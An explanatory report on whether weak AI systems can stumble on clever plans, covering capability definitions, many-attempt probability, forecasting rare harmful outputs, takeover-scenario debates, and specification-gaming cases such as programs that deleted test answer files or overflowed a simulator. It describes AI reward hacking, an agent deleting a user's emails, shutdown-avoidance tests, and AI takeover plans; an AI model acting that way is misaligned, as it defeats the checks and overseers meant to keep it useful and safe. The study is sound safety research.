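# Emergent capabilities in weak AI systems: can a simple system produce a clever plan by accident?

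## What counts as a weak system, a clever plan and an emergent ability

AI systems that usually fail at a kind of task sometimes produce one result far better than the rest. One game-playing program, for example, avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. An observer can draw three conclusions from such a result. The program may have tried many things, most of them bad, and got lucky with one that somebody noticed. It may have an ability that nobody knew about. Or the observer may be reading a plan into an accident.

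If the program was lucky, it goes back to failing when someone runs it again. If it has a real ability, it succeeds again, on similar tasks as well as the original one. If the plan existed only in the observer's mind, the program will probably keep doing the same thing even where it makes no sense.

### The machine-learning terms

Much of the evidence comes from language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues. They work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, other software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. The same model can therefore give a good answer and a bad answer to the same question. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices, so reusing it gives the same draw. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*,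 count only the scoring function as the model and treat the draw as part of its surroundings, so on their view a lucky draw is not a fact about the model.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns input into output. Large models have billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them, example by example, to improve the model's predictions. Training has a seed too, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Loss measures how bad the predictions are, so lower is better. A scaling law is a regular relationship between what developers put into training, such as parameters, data and computing power, and the result, usually the loss.

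Researchers test a trained model on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and score its answers using a rule called a metric. One metric might count only exactly correct answers, while another might give credit for each correct digit.

### Three senses of "weak"

People call a system weak in three different senses: it has few parameters, its algorithm is simple, or it seldom succeeds.

A pocket calculator has no learned parameters and runs a few fixed procedures, yet it is excellent at arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) compares calculators with language models and reports scores for a test of three-digit addition. A model with six billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. At addition, the six-billion-parameter model is therefore a weak system compared with the calculator.

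Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, even among language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted scores on an arithmetic benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. GPT-3 rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data, for instance, can lower it.

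Here, a "weak system" is one that usually fails at the kind of task in question, whatever its size, because a clever result is surprising only when the success rate is low. A "small model" is one with few parameters for its time. A small model can be strong at what its makers trained it for, while a huge one can be weak at something that looks easy. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the leading systems of early 2026 "jagged" because they answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

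### What makes a result a clever plan

In this report, a plan is a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. This definition is meant to leave open whether the system represents the goal, or anything at all.

The definition is thin because simple rules can produce outcomes that look intended. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) retells a famous example that the economist Thomas Schelling gave in 1971, after working it out by hand on a checkerboard. Red and blue residents live on a grid with some vacant squares. A resident moves to a nearby vacancy if too few of its eight neighbors share its color. With a threshold of only 30%, the grid sorts itself into solid red and blue districts. Someone who saw only the final map might wrongly suppose that a planner had drawn it or that the residents wanted to live apart. Similarly, we can't tell from a good sequence of moves alone how a program came to make them.

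"Clever" needs a definition too, because it partly describes what the observer expected. Judging an output clever requires a checker, meaning something that separates good outputs from bad ones, such as a test, a score, the rules of a game or a person. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that testing for an ability requires a set of queries and a success condition for each. In their example, testers want to know whether a man called Kevin can spot forged Ming vases. If they give him only Yuan vases, his success is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The choice of success condition matters even more for one-off surprises, because an observer who picks the condition after seeing the output can find cleverness almost anywhere.

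### One good output is not an ability

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. They also distinguish the claim that a batter can hit a home run from the claim that the batter can hit one on the next pitch. A single success settles the claim about that pitch but is only weak evidence for the general claim.

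How reliable is reliable? Researchers draw the line in very different places. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a question falls within a model's reach if the chance of a correct answer on one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, ask for much more. They divide problems by the model's success rate on each:

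- Below about 2.3%, they treat the model as incapable. The figure comes from the "rule of three" in statistics: if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/128.
- At 12.5% and above, they treat the model as capable, since eight attempts will then give at least one success on average. They intend this line to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses".
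- Anything between the two is a transitional state.

Even the stricter line is generous by everyday standards. A system that succeeds one time in eight has about a one-in-three chance of failing eight attempts in a row. Few people would say that a plumber who fixes one boiler in eight "can" fix a boiler. Here, "ability" and "capability" have their everyday meaning of being able to do a kind of task reliably, rather than having done it once.

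An average score can hide whether a model has lost abilities or become less reliable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) contains a constructed example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. The starting model solves nine tasks every time and never solves the tenth. If it changes so that it solves six tasks every time and the other four never, it has lost the ability to do three tasks. If it instead still solves all nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, it has lost no task entirely but is no longer reliable on any. The two changed models can have the same average of 24 successes in 40 attempts, since the first solves six tasks four times each and the second can solve nine tasks two or three times each. Telling them apart requires looking at the repeated attempts at each task.

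Consistency alone does not show ability either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of an agent (a model that acts through tools) on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over repeated runs. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A system that succeeds once in twenty tries scores 0.81 because it fails consistently. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. So a rise in average accuracy does not by itself show that occasional successes have become dependable.

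### Two routes to a clever result

A weak system can produce something clever in two ways. The first is chance plus selection, in which the system produces many varied outputs, nearly all of them poor, and a checker keeps the good one. The system doesn't need to improve, and much of the success is due to the checker, because without it the good output would go unnoticed among the bad ones. The second is training that gives the system an ability nobody aimed for or foresaw.

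An example from Wang and colleagues illustrates both. A problem requires five steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or roughly one in 400. The model then has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 independent attempts, so Wang and colleagues go a little too far when they class this as incapacity and expect 128 attempts to yield nothing. If four such models each make 128 attempts, at least one will probably solve the problem, and anyone who looks only at that model will see a weak model doing something it supposedly cannot do.

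If training raises the success rate on each step from 30% to 70%, the chance of solving the whole five-step problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Each step is now a little over twice as likely to succeed, and the whole problem is about seventy times as likely to be solved, although nobody trained the model on five-step problems. Wang and colleagues tested this with artificial algebra systems, so that the models could not have memorized the answers. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The success rate on the chains followed the product of the success rates on the steps fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

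The two routes can also combine. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Training has nothing to reward if every attempt fails, but one lucky success can make the next more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates a new ability or only brings out an existing one, partly because they disagree about whether succeeding once in a thousand attempts counts as already having the ability.

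### Two meanings of "emergent"

An ability that nobody foresaw is called "emergent", a term older than machine learning. Machine learning researchers usually trace it to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that knowing them is enough to work out everything else. In large systems, he wrote, "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Superconductivity was a favorite example, because physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain it for 30 years before they did so.

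Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, whether gradual or sharp, and "phase transition" for only the sharp ones.

Since then the word has had a wide and a narrow meaning. An explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes both. In the wide sense, everything a neural network learns is emergent, because people design the network's structure and training procedure, but nobody writes in the abilities that training produces. This is equally true of a model's grammar, its arithmetic and its mistakes, so calling an ability emergent in this sense adds no information about it.

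In the narrow sense, which comes from Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve of the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays flat near the level of random guessing and then climbs well above it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti and colleagues, describes this as the most widely used definition in academic work.

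CSET points out that Wei and colleagues' definition, "absent in the small, present in the large", also fits steady improvement if taken literally. A professional basketball player, for example, has skills that the same person lacked at age five. Wei and colleagues clearly mean something more sudden, though researchers disagree about whether the jumps they reported are real or come from the choice of metric. In their definition, "unpredictable" means only that the ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, and another method might do better. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an emergent capability arises unexpectedly during training and is hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

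Some scientists who study complex systems think that the narrow sense misuses the word. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve it for cases in which a network forms new, simpler internal descriptions that support its success, so a jump in a score would not be enough. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning a property of the whole that the parts lack, and notes that nobody has shown suddenness or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for it. They may well be right about the science of emergence, but the narrow sense is useful for studying accidental cleverness because test scores can prove a claim of emergence wrong. "Emergent ability" therefore has the narrow sense here. It does not mean that a model taught itself something, although CSET notes that an American news program described it in almost those words.

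### Why the distinction matters for safety

Decisions about AI safety often assume that a weak system is harmless and that the next one will be only a little stronger. The first assumption may fail because someone who can make a thousand attempts and check each one needs only one good output, which an unreliable system can produce by chance. The second may fail because of emergent abilities. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that nobody can safely infer from one model's abilities what the next, larger model of the same type will be able to do.

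Tests give only limited evidence that a system is weak. A model judged weak can later prove more capable without any change to the model itself. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which researchers discovered after training and which made models much better at mathematics. Tests are also much better at showing that a capability is present than that it is absent. CFG imagines a hundred tests designed to catch a model lying. A single lie would be strong evidence that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers would show only that it did not lie in those cases. A model that lies 1% of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of passing all hundred tests, and if a million people then ask it one question each, about ten thousand of them will get a lie.

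## Theory: how likely a weak system is to find a good plan by chance

A system that picks its steps at random can find a good plan by chance. How often this happens depends mostly on how many tries it gets and how much feedback it receives along the way.

### Blind search and search with feedback

Suppose a plan has ten steps with eight options each, and only one sequence of choices works. There are 8¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion. A system that guesses whole sequences at random, and gets only a pass or fail for each, will need about a billion guesses on average.

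Now suppose something confirms each right step as soon as the system takes it. The system tries options for the first step until one works, then moves on to the second. Without being any cleverer, it now needs at most eight tries per step, so at most 80 in all, and about 45 on average.

To match that average of 45 guesses without feedback, the system would have to choose correctly about 68% of the time at every step, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing. A system that accurate is hardly guessing, so for a weak system, feedback usually matters more than cleverness. Even one checkpoint helps a lot. If something confirms the first five steps as a block, the search takes at most 2 × 8⁵ tries, or 65,536.

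Feedback helps more as plans get longer. A system that gets feedback at each step needs at most 160 tries to find a twenty-step plan, while one that guesses whole plans has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ sequences to choose from. At a million guesses a second, a computer could try every ten-step sequence in 18 minutes, but trying every twenty-step sequence would take about 36,500 years. So blind search can work, but only for short plans that can be tested quickly.

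The classic illustration is a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986. Its target was a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible strings of that length, far too many to try in the lifetime of the universe. Dawkins's program started from a random string, copied it repeatedly with occasional errors, and kept whichever copy most resembled the target. In the run he printed, it reached the target in 43 generations. The program is very simple, but its checker contains the answer. Dawkins warned that evolution has no such distant target, and someone looking for an undiscovered plan doesn't have one either.

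Real problems also differ from this example because many different plans may work. If one sequence in a million succeeds, blind search needs about a million tries, however many steps there are. Feedback can also mislead, as when capturing a piece in chess looks like progress but loses the game. Building a checker that tells real progress from a dead end may take more insight than the search itself.

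### Many attempts

Language models seldom guess blindly. On a hard problem, a weak model may have some small chance of success, p, on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001) has a 63% chance of solving it at least once if it tries 1,000 times (N = 1,000). When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. It is about 63% when the product is 1 and about 95% when the product is 3. A model with a tenth of the success rate therefore needs ten times as many attempts to have the same chance, which may still cost less than using a better model.

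Having many users has the same effect as making many attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It will give one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any particular day is again 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none.

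The formula assumes that p is the same for every problem, which is rarely true. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 problems on which a model succeeds once per 1,000 attempts on average. If p is 0.001 for every problem, a thousand attempts at each will solve about 632 of them. If the model instead solves one problem every time and the others never, a thousand attempts at each will solve only one. Any spread in difficulty makes the expected total lower than the formula gives for the average p, so researchers have to measure how much repetition helps.

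The formula also assumes a perfect checker. Suppose a checker accepts every good answer but also one bad answer in 100. Out of 1,000 attempts at p = 0.001, it will accept about one good answer and ten bad ones, so an accepted answer has about a 9% chance of being good.

Faulty checkers are a practical problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and long tasks, describes an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software and automatic tests check the fixes. In 31% of the apparent successes, the fix passed only because the tests were too weak. In another 33%, the fault report or the comments on it contained the solution. Removing both groups cut one leading system's score from 12.5% to 4.0%.

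### Long plans

If a system gets each step right with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability rⁿ. At 90% per step, it completes a 20-step plan 12% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive from this that the longest plan a system can complete with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(r) steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length of plan completed half the time |
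|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | about 2 steps |
| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 steps |

Going from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable plan ten times as long.

Repeating the whole plan helps mainly when the plan is short. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, twenty attempts at a 20-step plan give about a 93% chance that at least one succeeds. With a 100-step plan, only about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds. Checking each step works much better. If the system can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the system completes the 20-step plan in a single attempt 82% of the time.

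A system can retry a failed step only if the failure did no lasting damage, which makes finding a plan very different from carrying it out. The system can search for a plan on paper or in a simulator, where a thousand failures do almost no harm. When it acts on the plan, a failed step may spend the money, break the machine or alert an opponent, and the system may not get a second attempt.

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment that separated planning from execution. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn. Each model had to look up the number and add it to a running total, so it needed no plan of its own and no outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15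 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain a mistake.

The models did worse than this because their errors were not independent. Accuracy fell as the conversation got longer, and earlier mistakes lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues varied the number of errors in the models' earlier answers and found that the more errors there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

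Dependence between steps can also make success more common than rⁿ implies. Suppose a system averages 90% per step because nine runs in ten go perfectly and the tenth fails at every step. It will complete 20 steps 90% of the time, not the 12% that rⁿ gives. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar split in Vending-Bench, a long test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs with a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The survey treats independent errors as a useful baseline and not as a law, which seems right. The formula explains why long plans are hard, but predicting how often a particular system will finish one requires watching it attempt whole plans.

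### What a run of failures rules out

The many-attempts formula also shows how high a system's success rate could still be after it fails n tests in a row. At a true rate of p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Wang and colleagues based their threshold for incapacity on this result, which is called the rule of three.

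After 1,000 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. A rate just under that would still produce about 30 successes if the system later gets 10,000 attempts. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million attempts without a success.

The bound also applies only to the kind of test that the testers ran. Angell and colleagues used one model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested, and estimated how often those models would give a harmful answer. Rewording could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings, though a typical rewording has less effect. A thousand tests with the original wording would almost certainly have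 produced no harmful answer.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small samples

Running millions of tests is seldom practical, so researchers try to estimate how often rare events occur from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

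A tester learns very little from a pass or a fail. Two queries may both have produced harmless answers, although one had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong and the other a one-in-a-hundred chance. Jones and colleagues therefore measured each query's "elicitation probability", p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behavior being tested. If the behavior is writing one exact sentence, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gives each token, without sampling.

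They then looked at how the riskiest query gets riskier as the number of queries grows. The useful quantity is −ln p, which is large when p is tiny and falls to zero as p approaches 1. For the riskiest queries, their method assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Some invented figures show what this means:

- Among 100 queries, the riskiest has −ln p = 20, so p is about two in a billion.
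- Among 1,000 queries, the riskiest has −ln p = 10, so p is about one in 22,000.
- If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 will have −ln p = 5, so p is about 0.7%.
- The riskiest of 100,000 will have −ln p = 2.5, so p is about 8%.

In this example, a test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly not trigger the behavior, but a deployment with 100,000 would include a query with about a one-in-twelve chance of triggering it. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which makes the pattern a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extend it.

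Their main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the riskiest request in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

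The method also worked fairly well on a different kind of behavior. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice the likelier one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

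The method's forecasts may be unreliable because a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the sample. The large sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones and came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and attackers do so on purpose. It is also unclear whether the method would predict clever plans. In the main test, the model presumably knew much of the chemistry, and the rare event was a failure to refuse. The chance of solving a problem that is too hard for the model may not follow the same line.

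When a behavior can take many forms, researchers have to estimate p by sampling, which can easily miss rare events. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, there is a 95% chance that 500 tries will include none. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts for one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have needed by repeatedly sampling the original model.

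They also used these estimates to predict the riskiest query in a larger set, with good results. But both sets contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, split at random, so this was easier than predicting the effect of new requests.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's parameters, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a method that doesn't need this access and uses it to estimate how often prompts make each of 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become more accurate.

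### Is the danger in the plan or in the planner?

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post that retells a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that a working plan found by a weak system could be dangerous even if the system is not. In the post's example, nearly all possible plans for curing cancer would fail. Most of those that would work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them. So even if a program had no goals and only printed plans, most of the working plans it printed would be dangerous. Reading the plans before using them might not help, since a reader may fail to recognize a harmful plan and may have to go through a huge number before reaching a good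 one.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that replacing "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" keeps the argument's structure but makes it clearly wrong, because chess programs search through moves and nobody gets hurt. Ngo was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy. Goals such as founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, fall between these two. Ngo guessed that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. The argument doesn't include a threshold for how hard a task must be before the danger begins.

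Other commenters tried to explain why chess is safe. One suggested that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the real world. Another pointed out that a chess program can only choose among legal moves. A general system that searched for the surest way to win might instead suggest asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, to hint at an affair.

Ngo's reply defeats the argument as a general claim, and the argument has a further problem when applied to weak systems. It concerns the share of working plans that are dangerous, but a weak system has to find a working plan first, and it almost never will if the goal is hard and there is no feedback along the way. A language model also does not draw evenly from all possible plans. It mostly proposes plans that resemble what people have written, and it is unclear what share of those would be dangerous.

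The argument is more worrying if a checker rewards success and ignores harm. For example, a drug-design program might have the sole target of fewer deaths in fifty years' time. A drug that made its users sterile would score well, because people who are never born cannot die. The program could select this drug without hostile intent or any understanding of people. A program that simple would also be unable to hide the effect, so a reviewer could catch it by asking what the drug did to fertility, but the danger is that nobody would ask.

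### Could a weak system do great harm?

Bad plans might also succeed if an AI tries enough of them. In the comments on *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, one person notes that humanity only has to lose once, so an AI could try a dozen stupid plans in parallel. If the plans were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 72% if each had a 10% chance, and 1.2% if each had a one in 1,000 chance. They would probably not be independent, because the first failure would put people on guard. In the commenter's example, an AI texts everyone instructions and a promise of money, and phone companies could stop it by turning off text messages for a while.

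Another commenter argues that strange but effective plans are hard to find without a way to test them. Video-game players have found absurd-looking glitches that let them finish a game very fast, but finding one usually takes many trials on a perfect copy of the game, and nobody has a perfect copy of society to practice on.

Some people hope that failed attempts would serve as a warning. Suppose a thousand AIs each plan to seize power as soon as they are ready. They all need ten years to prepare, but their estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of two years. The most optimistic AI typically makes the first attempt after about three and a half years and fails. People then learn of the danger while they can still do something about it.

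This is extreme-value reasoning again, and it depends on the thousand estimates being independent, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake. With only three independent estimates, the first attempt would come after about eight years, when it might well succeed. A cautious AI might also wait until it was nearly certain of winning. And if AI improves quickly, a newer and more capable system could be ready before the older ones try.

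A warning is useful only if people respond to it, and *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) doubts that they would. It argues that the AI in most takeover stories has to be brilliant because the human defenders are assumed to be fairly competent, but a moderately capable AI might be enough against careless ones. In its scenarios, a government orders a company to drop its safety measures, companies skip a safety technique because it raises costs by 2%, and people openly help a harmful AI because they find it profitable. As evidence of carelessness, it cites a director of alignment (the field of making AI do what people intend) at Meta who connected an AI agent to her real email account. The agent began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

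*Slopworld 2035* tells a similar story, in which AI that is "dumber than us" ruins humanity through hype, overconfidence and greed. These scenarios show that harm does not logically require a brilliant AI, but they give no way to estimate how likely such harm is. One commenter on the ASI post objects that without rapid self-improvement, an AI is much less likely to kill everyone. A smaller disaster might also destroy the chip factories and laboratories that further AI progress depends on.

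People also disagree about whether a dangerous AI could remain obviously incompetent. Skeptics argue that a system could correct its overconfidence after a few mistakes, and that an AI that failed to do even this would be unlikely to manage something as difficult as causing a catastrophe. Their argument is convincing where mistakes come to light quickly, as when a system that predicts medical test results can compare its predictions with thousands of past cases. It is much less convincing for designing a more powerful successor or engineering an organism, because there are few past cases to learn from and the first bad mistake could itself be the catastrophe.

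People can also make up for a system's weak planning. Another comment on *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* imagines an attacker who brainstorms with a language model instead of recruiting knowledgeable accomplices. If the model proposes a hundred plans and 99 are useless, an attacker with the expertise to recognize the good one doesn't need a better planner. An attacker without that expertise would still have to choose among a hundred plans that may all sound equally plausible, and then carry one out.

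## Case reports: simple programs that found moves nobody intended

Programmers and researchers have described many simple programs that found surprising moves by trying many options and keeping whatever scored well. The program that paused Tetris forever is a good first example because its author explained how each part works and reported its failures.

### A program that paused to avoid losing

The programmer Tom Murphy wanted to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. He presented the result in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) at a joke conference on April Fools' Day, but the program is real.

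The program has to work out what counts as winning before it can play. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games usually keep facts such as the score, the number of lives and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy played each game briefly and recorded the memory at every frame, 60 times a second. The program then looked for bytes that went up during the recording, on the assumption that winning always makes some number rise. It used neither the picture nor the sound, and it had no information about what any byte stood for.

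A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., the level number falls from 4 back to 1 when the player enters a new world. The program therefore builds ordered lists of bytes and compares them the way a dictionary orders words. A higher world number always counts as progress, and the level number matters only if the world number is unchanged. The program makes many such lists, partly at random, from different parts of the recording. It gives the most weight to lists whose values are much higher at the end of the recording than at the start.

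To play, the program uses an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. An emulator can save the game at any instant and return to it later, so the program can try some button presses, see what they do to the memory and take them back. Murphy first had it try all 256 combinations of the eight buttons at every frame and keep the best one. Mario at best twitched in place, because one frame of input rarely changes anything right away. The version that worked uses ten-frame snippets of Murphy's own play as building blocks:

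1. The program keeps 40 candidate futures, each a list of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames (at most about 13 seconds).
2. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
3. After each possible move, it plays out all 40 futures and checks how far the listed bytes rise.
4. It commits to the ten frames with the best score, which depends on the futures that go well.
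5. It replaces the worst futures with random new ones or altered copies of the best one, and starts again.

The program makes about 1,600 trial runs to choose each sixth of a second of play, and an hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of a game. This is slow, but the search would be hopeless without the rising bytes, which give the program feedback every ten frames.

Playfun beat the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time. It also found a bug in the game. Any contact with an enemy counts as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even if the enemy is above him. In Tetris, it placed the pieces worse than random, probably because each piece earns a few points as soon as it lands, and it never cleared a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

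The same program also paused in Bubble Bobble, a game in which small dinosaurs trap monsters in bubbles, and this time the pause worked. On its last life and in danger, the program paused for about a thousand frames, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters.

The program paused because of how it scored its options, not to gain time to think, as a person would. Murphy had to press Start to get into the game, so that button was among the snippets, and during play it pauses the game. The dinosaur can't die while the game is paused. Some counters, such as the one that tracks the music, keep rising during a pause, so pausing probably scored as modest progress. That was the best score available when every other option led to death.

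The program kept searching while the game was paused. In a thousand frames it completed a hundred rounds, discarding bad futures and trying new ones in each. Eventually one scored better than waiting, and the program took it. The pause gave the program time to find a way out, although nothing in the program had that purpose. In Tetris, presumably no future of 13 seconds or less could rescue a nearly full board, so waiting stayed the best option indefinitely.

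### Evolved programs that exploited their tests

Murphy's checker was a guess at what winning looks like. In digital evolution, researchers usually write the checker themselves. They use essentially the same method Dawkins used to reach his line from *Hamlet*, but apply it to programs instead of strings of letters. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers in the field, many about programs that got a high score without doing the job.

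In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could play on squares enormously far away. Versions that opened with such a move won many games because their opponents expanded the board in memory to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

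In the same year, a researcher named Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller had to brake the plane quickly without putting too much force on it or its pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

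The speed with which the search found this solution suggests why such things happen. Braking well takes many correct adjustments, but a single enormous force is enough to make the simulator fail. Random changes will usually produce the simpler solution first, and the checker does not distinguish it from the intended one.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, also found solutions nobody intended. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and a test that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the researchers scored programs on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many obviously broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files, and without them the test gave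 every program a perfect score.

The file deletion is more likely than the empty list to have been a pure accident, though it looks more cunning. A program that returns an empty list scores higher than its rivals, so selection favors it. The program that deleted the files gained no advantage, because the deletion raised its rivals' scores to the same level as its own. Someone who saw only the perfect scores and the missing files could easily imagine that the program had a motive.

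These programs are weak only in some senses. The tic-tac-toe player could presumably crash the same opponents repeatedly, so it had a real ability, though not the one its makers wanted. The luck was in the search, when a random change first produced a far-off move. Whether the aircraft controller is any good also depends on how success is defined, since it reliably gets a perfect score in a faulty simulator but would wreck a real plane.

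### When the surprise is a discovery

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to that collection that covers machine learning more widely. It contains 26 stories, 16 of them newly documented. Many involve large models, but some of the best come from very simple learners.

Bird and Layzell used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. They left out the capacitors that normally set the rhythm, to force an unusual solution. One evolved circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal fluctuated wildly. The circuit was a radio, amplifying waves from computers in the laboratory instead of producing its own signal. It scored well because the test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, during which the signal looked steady enough.

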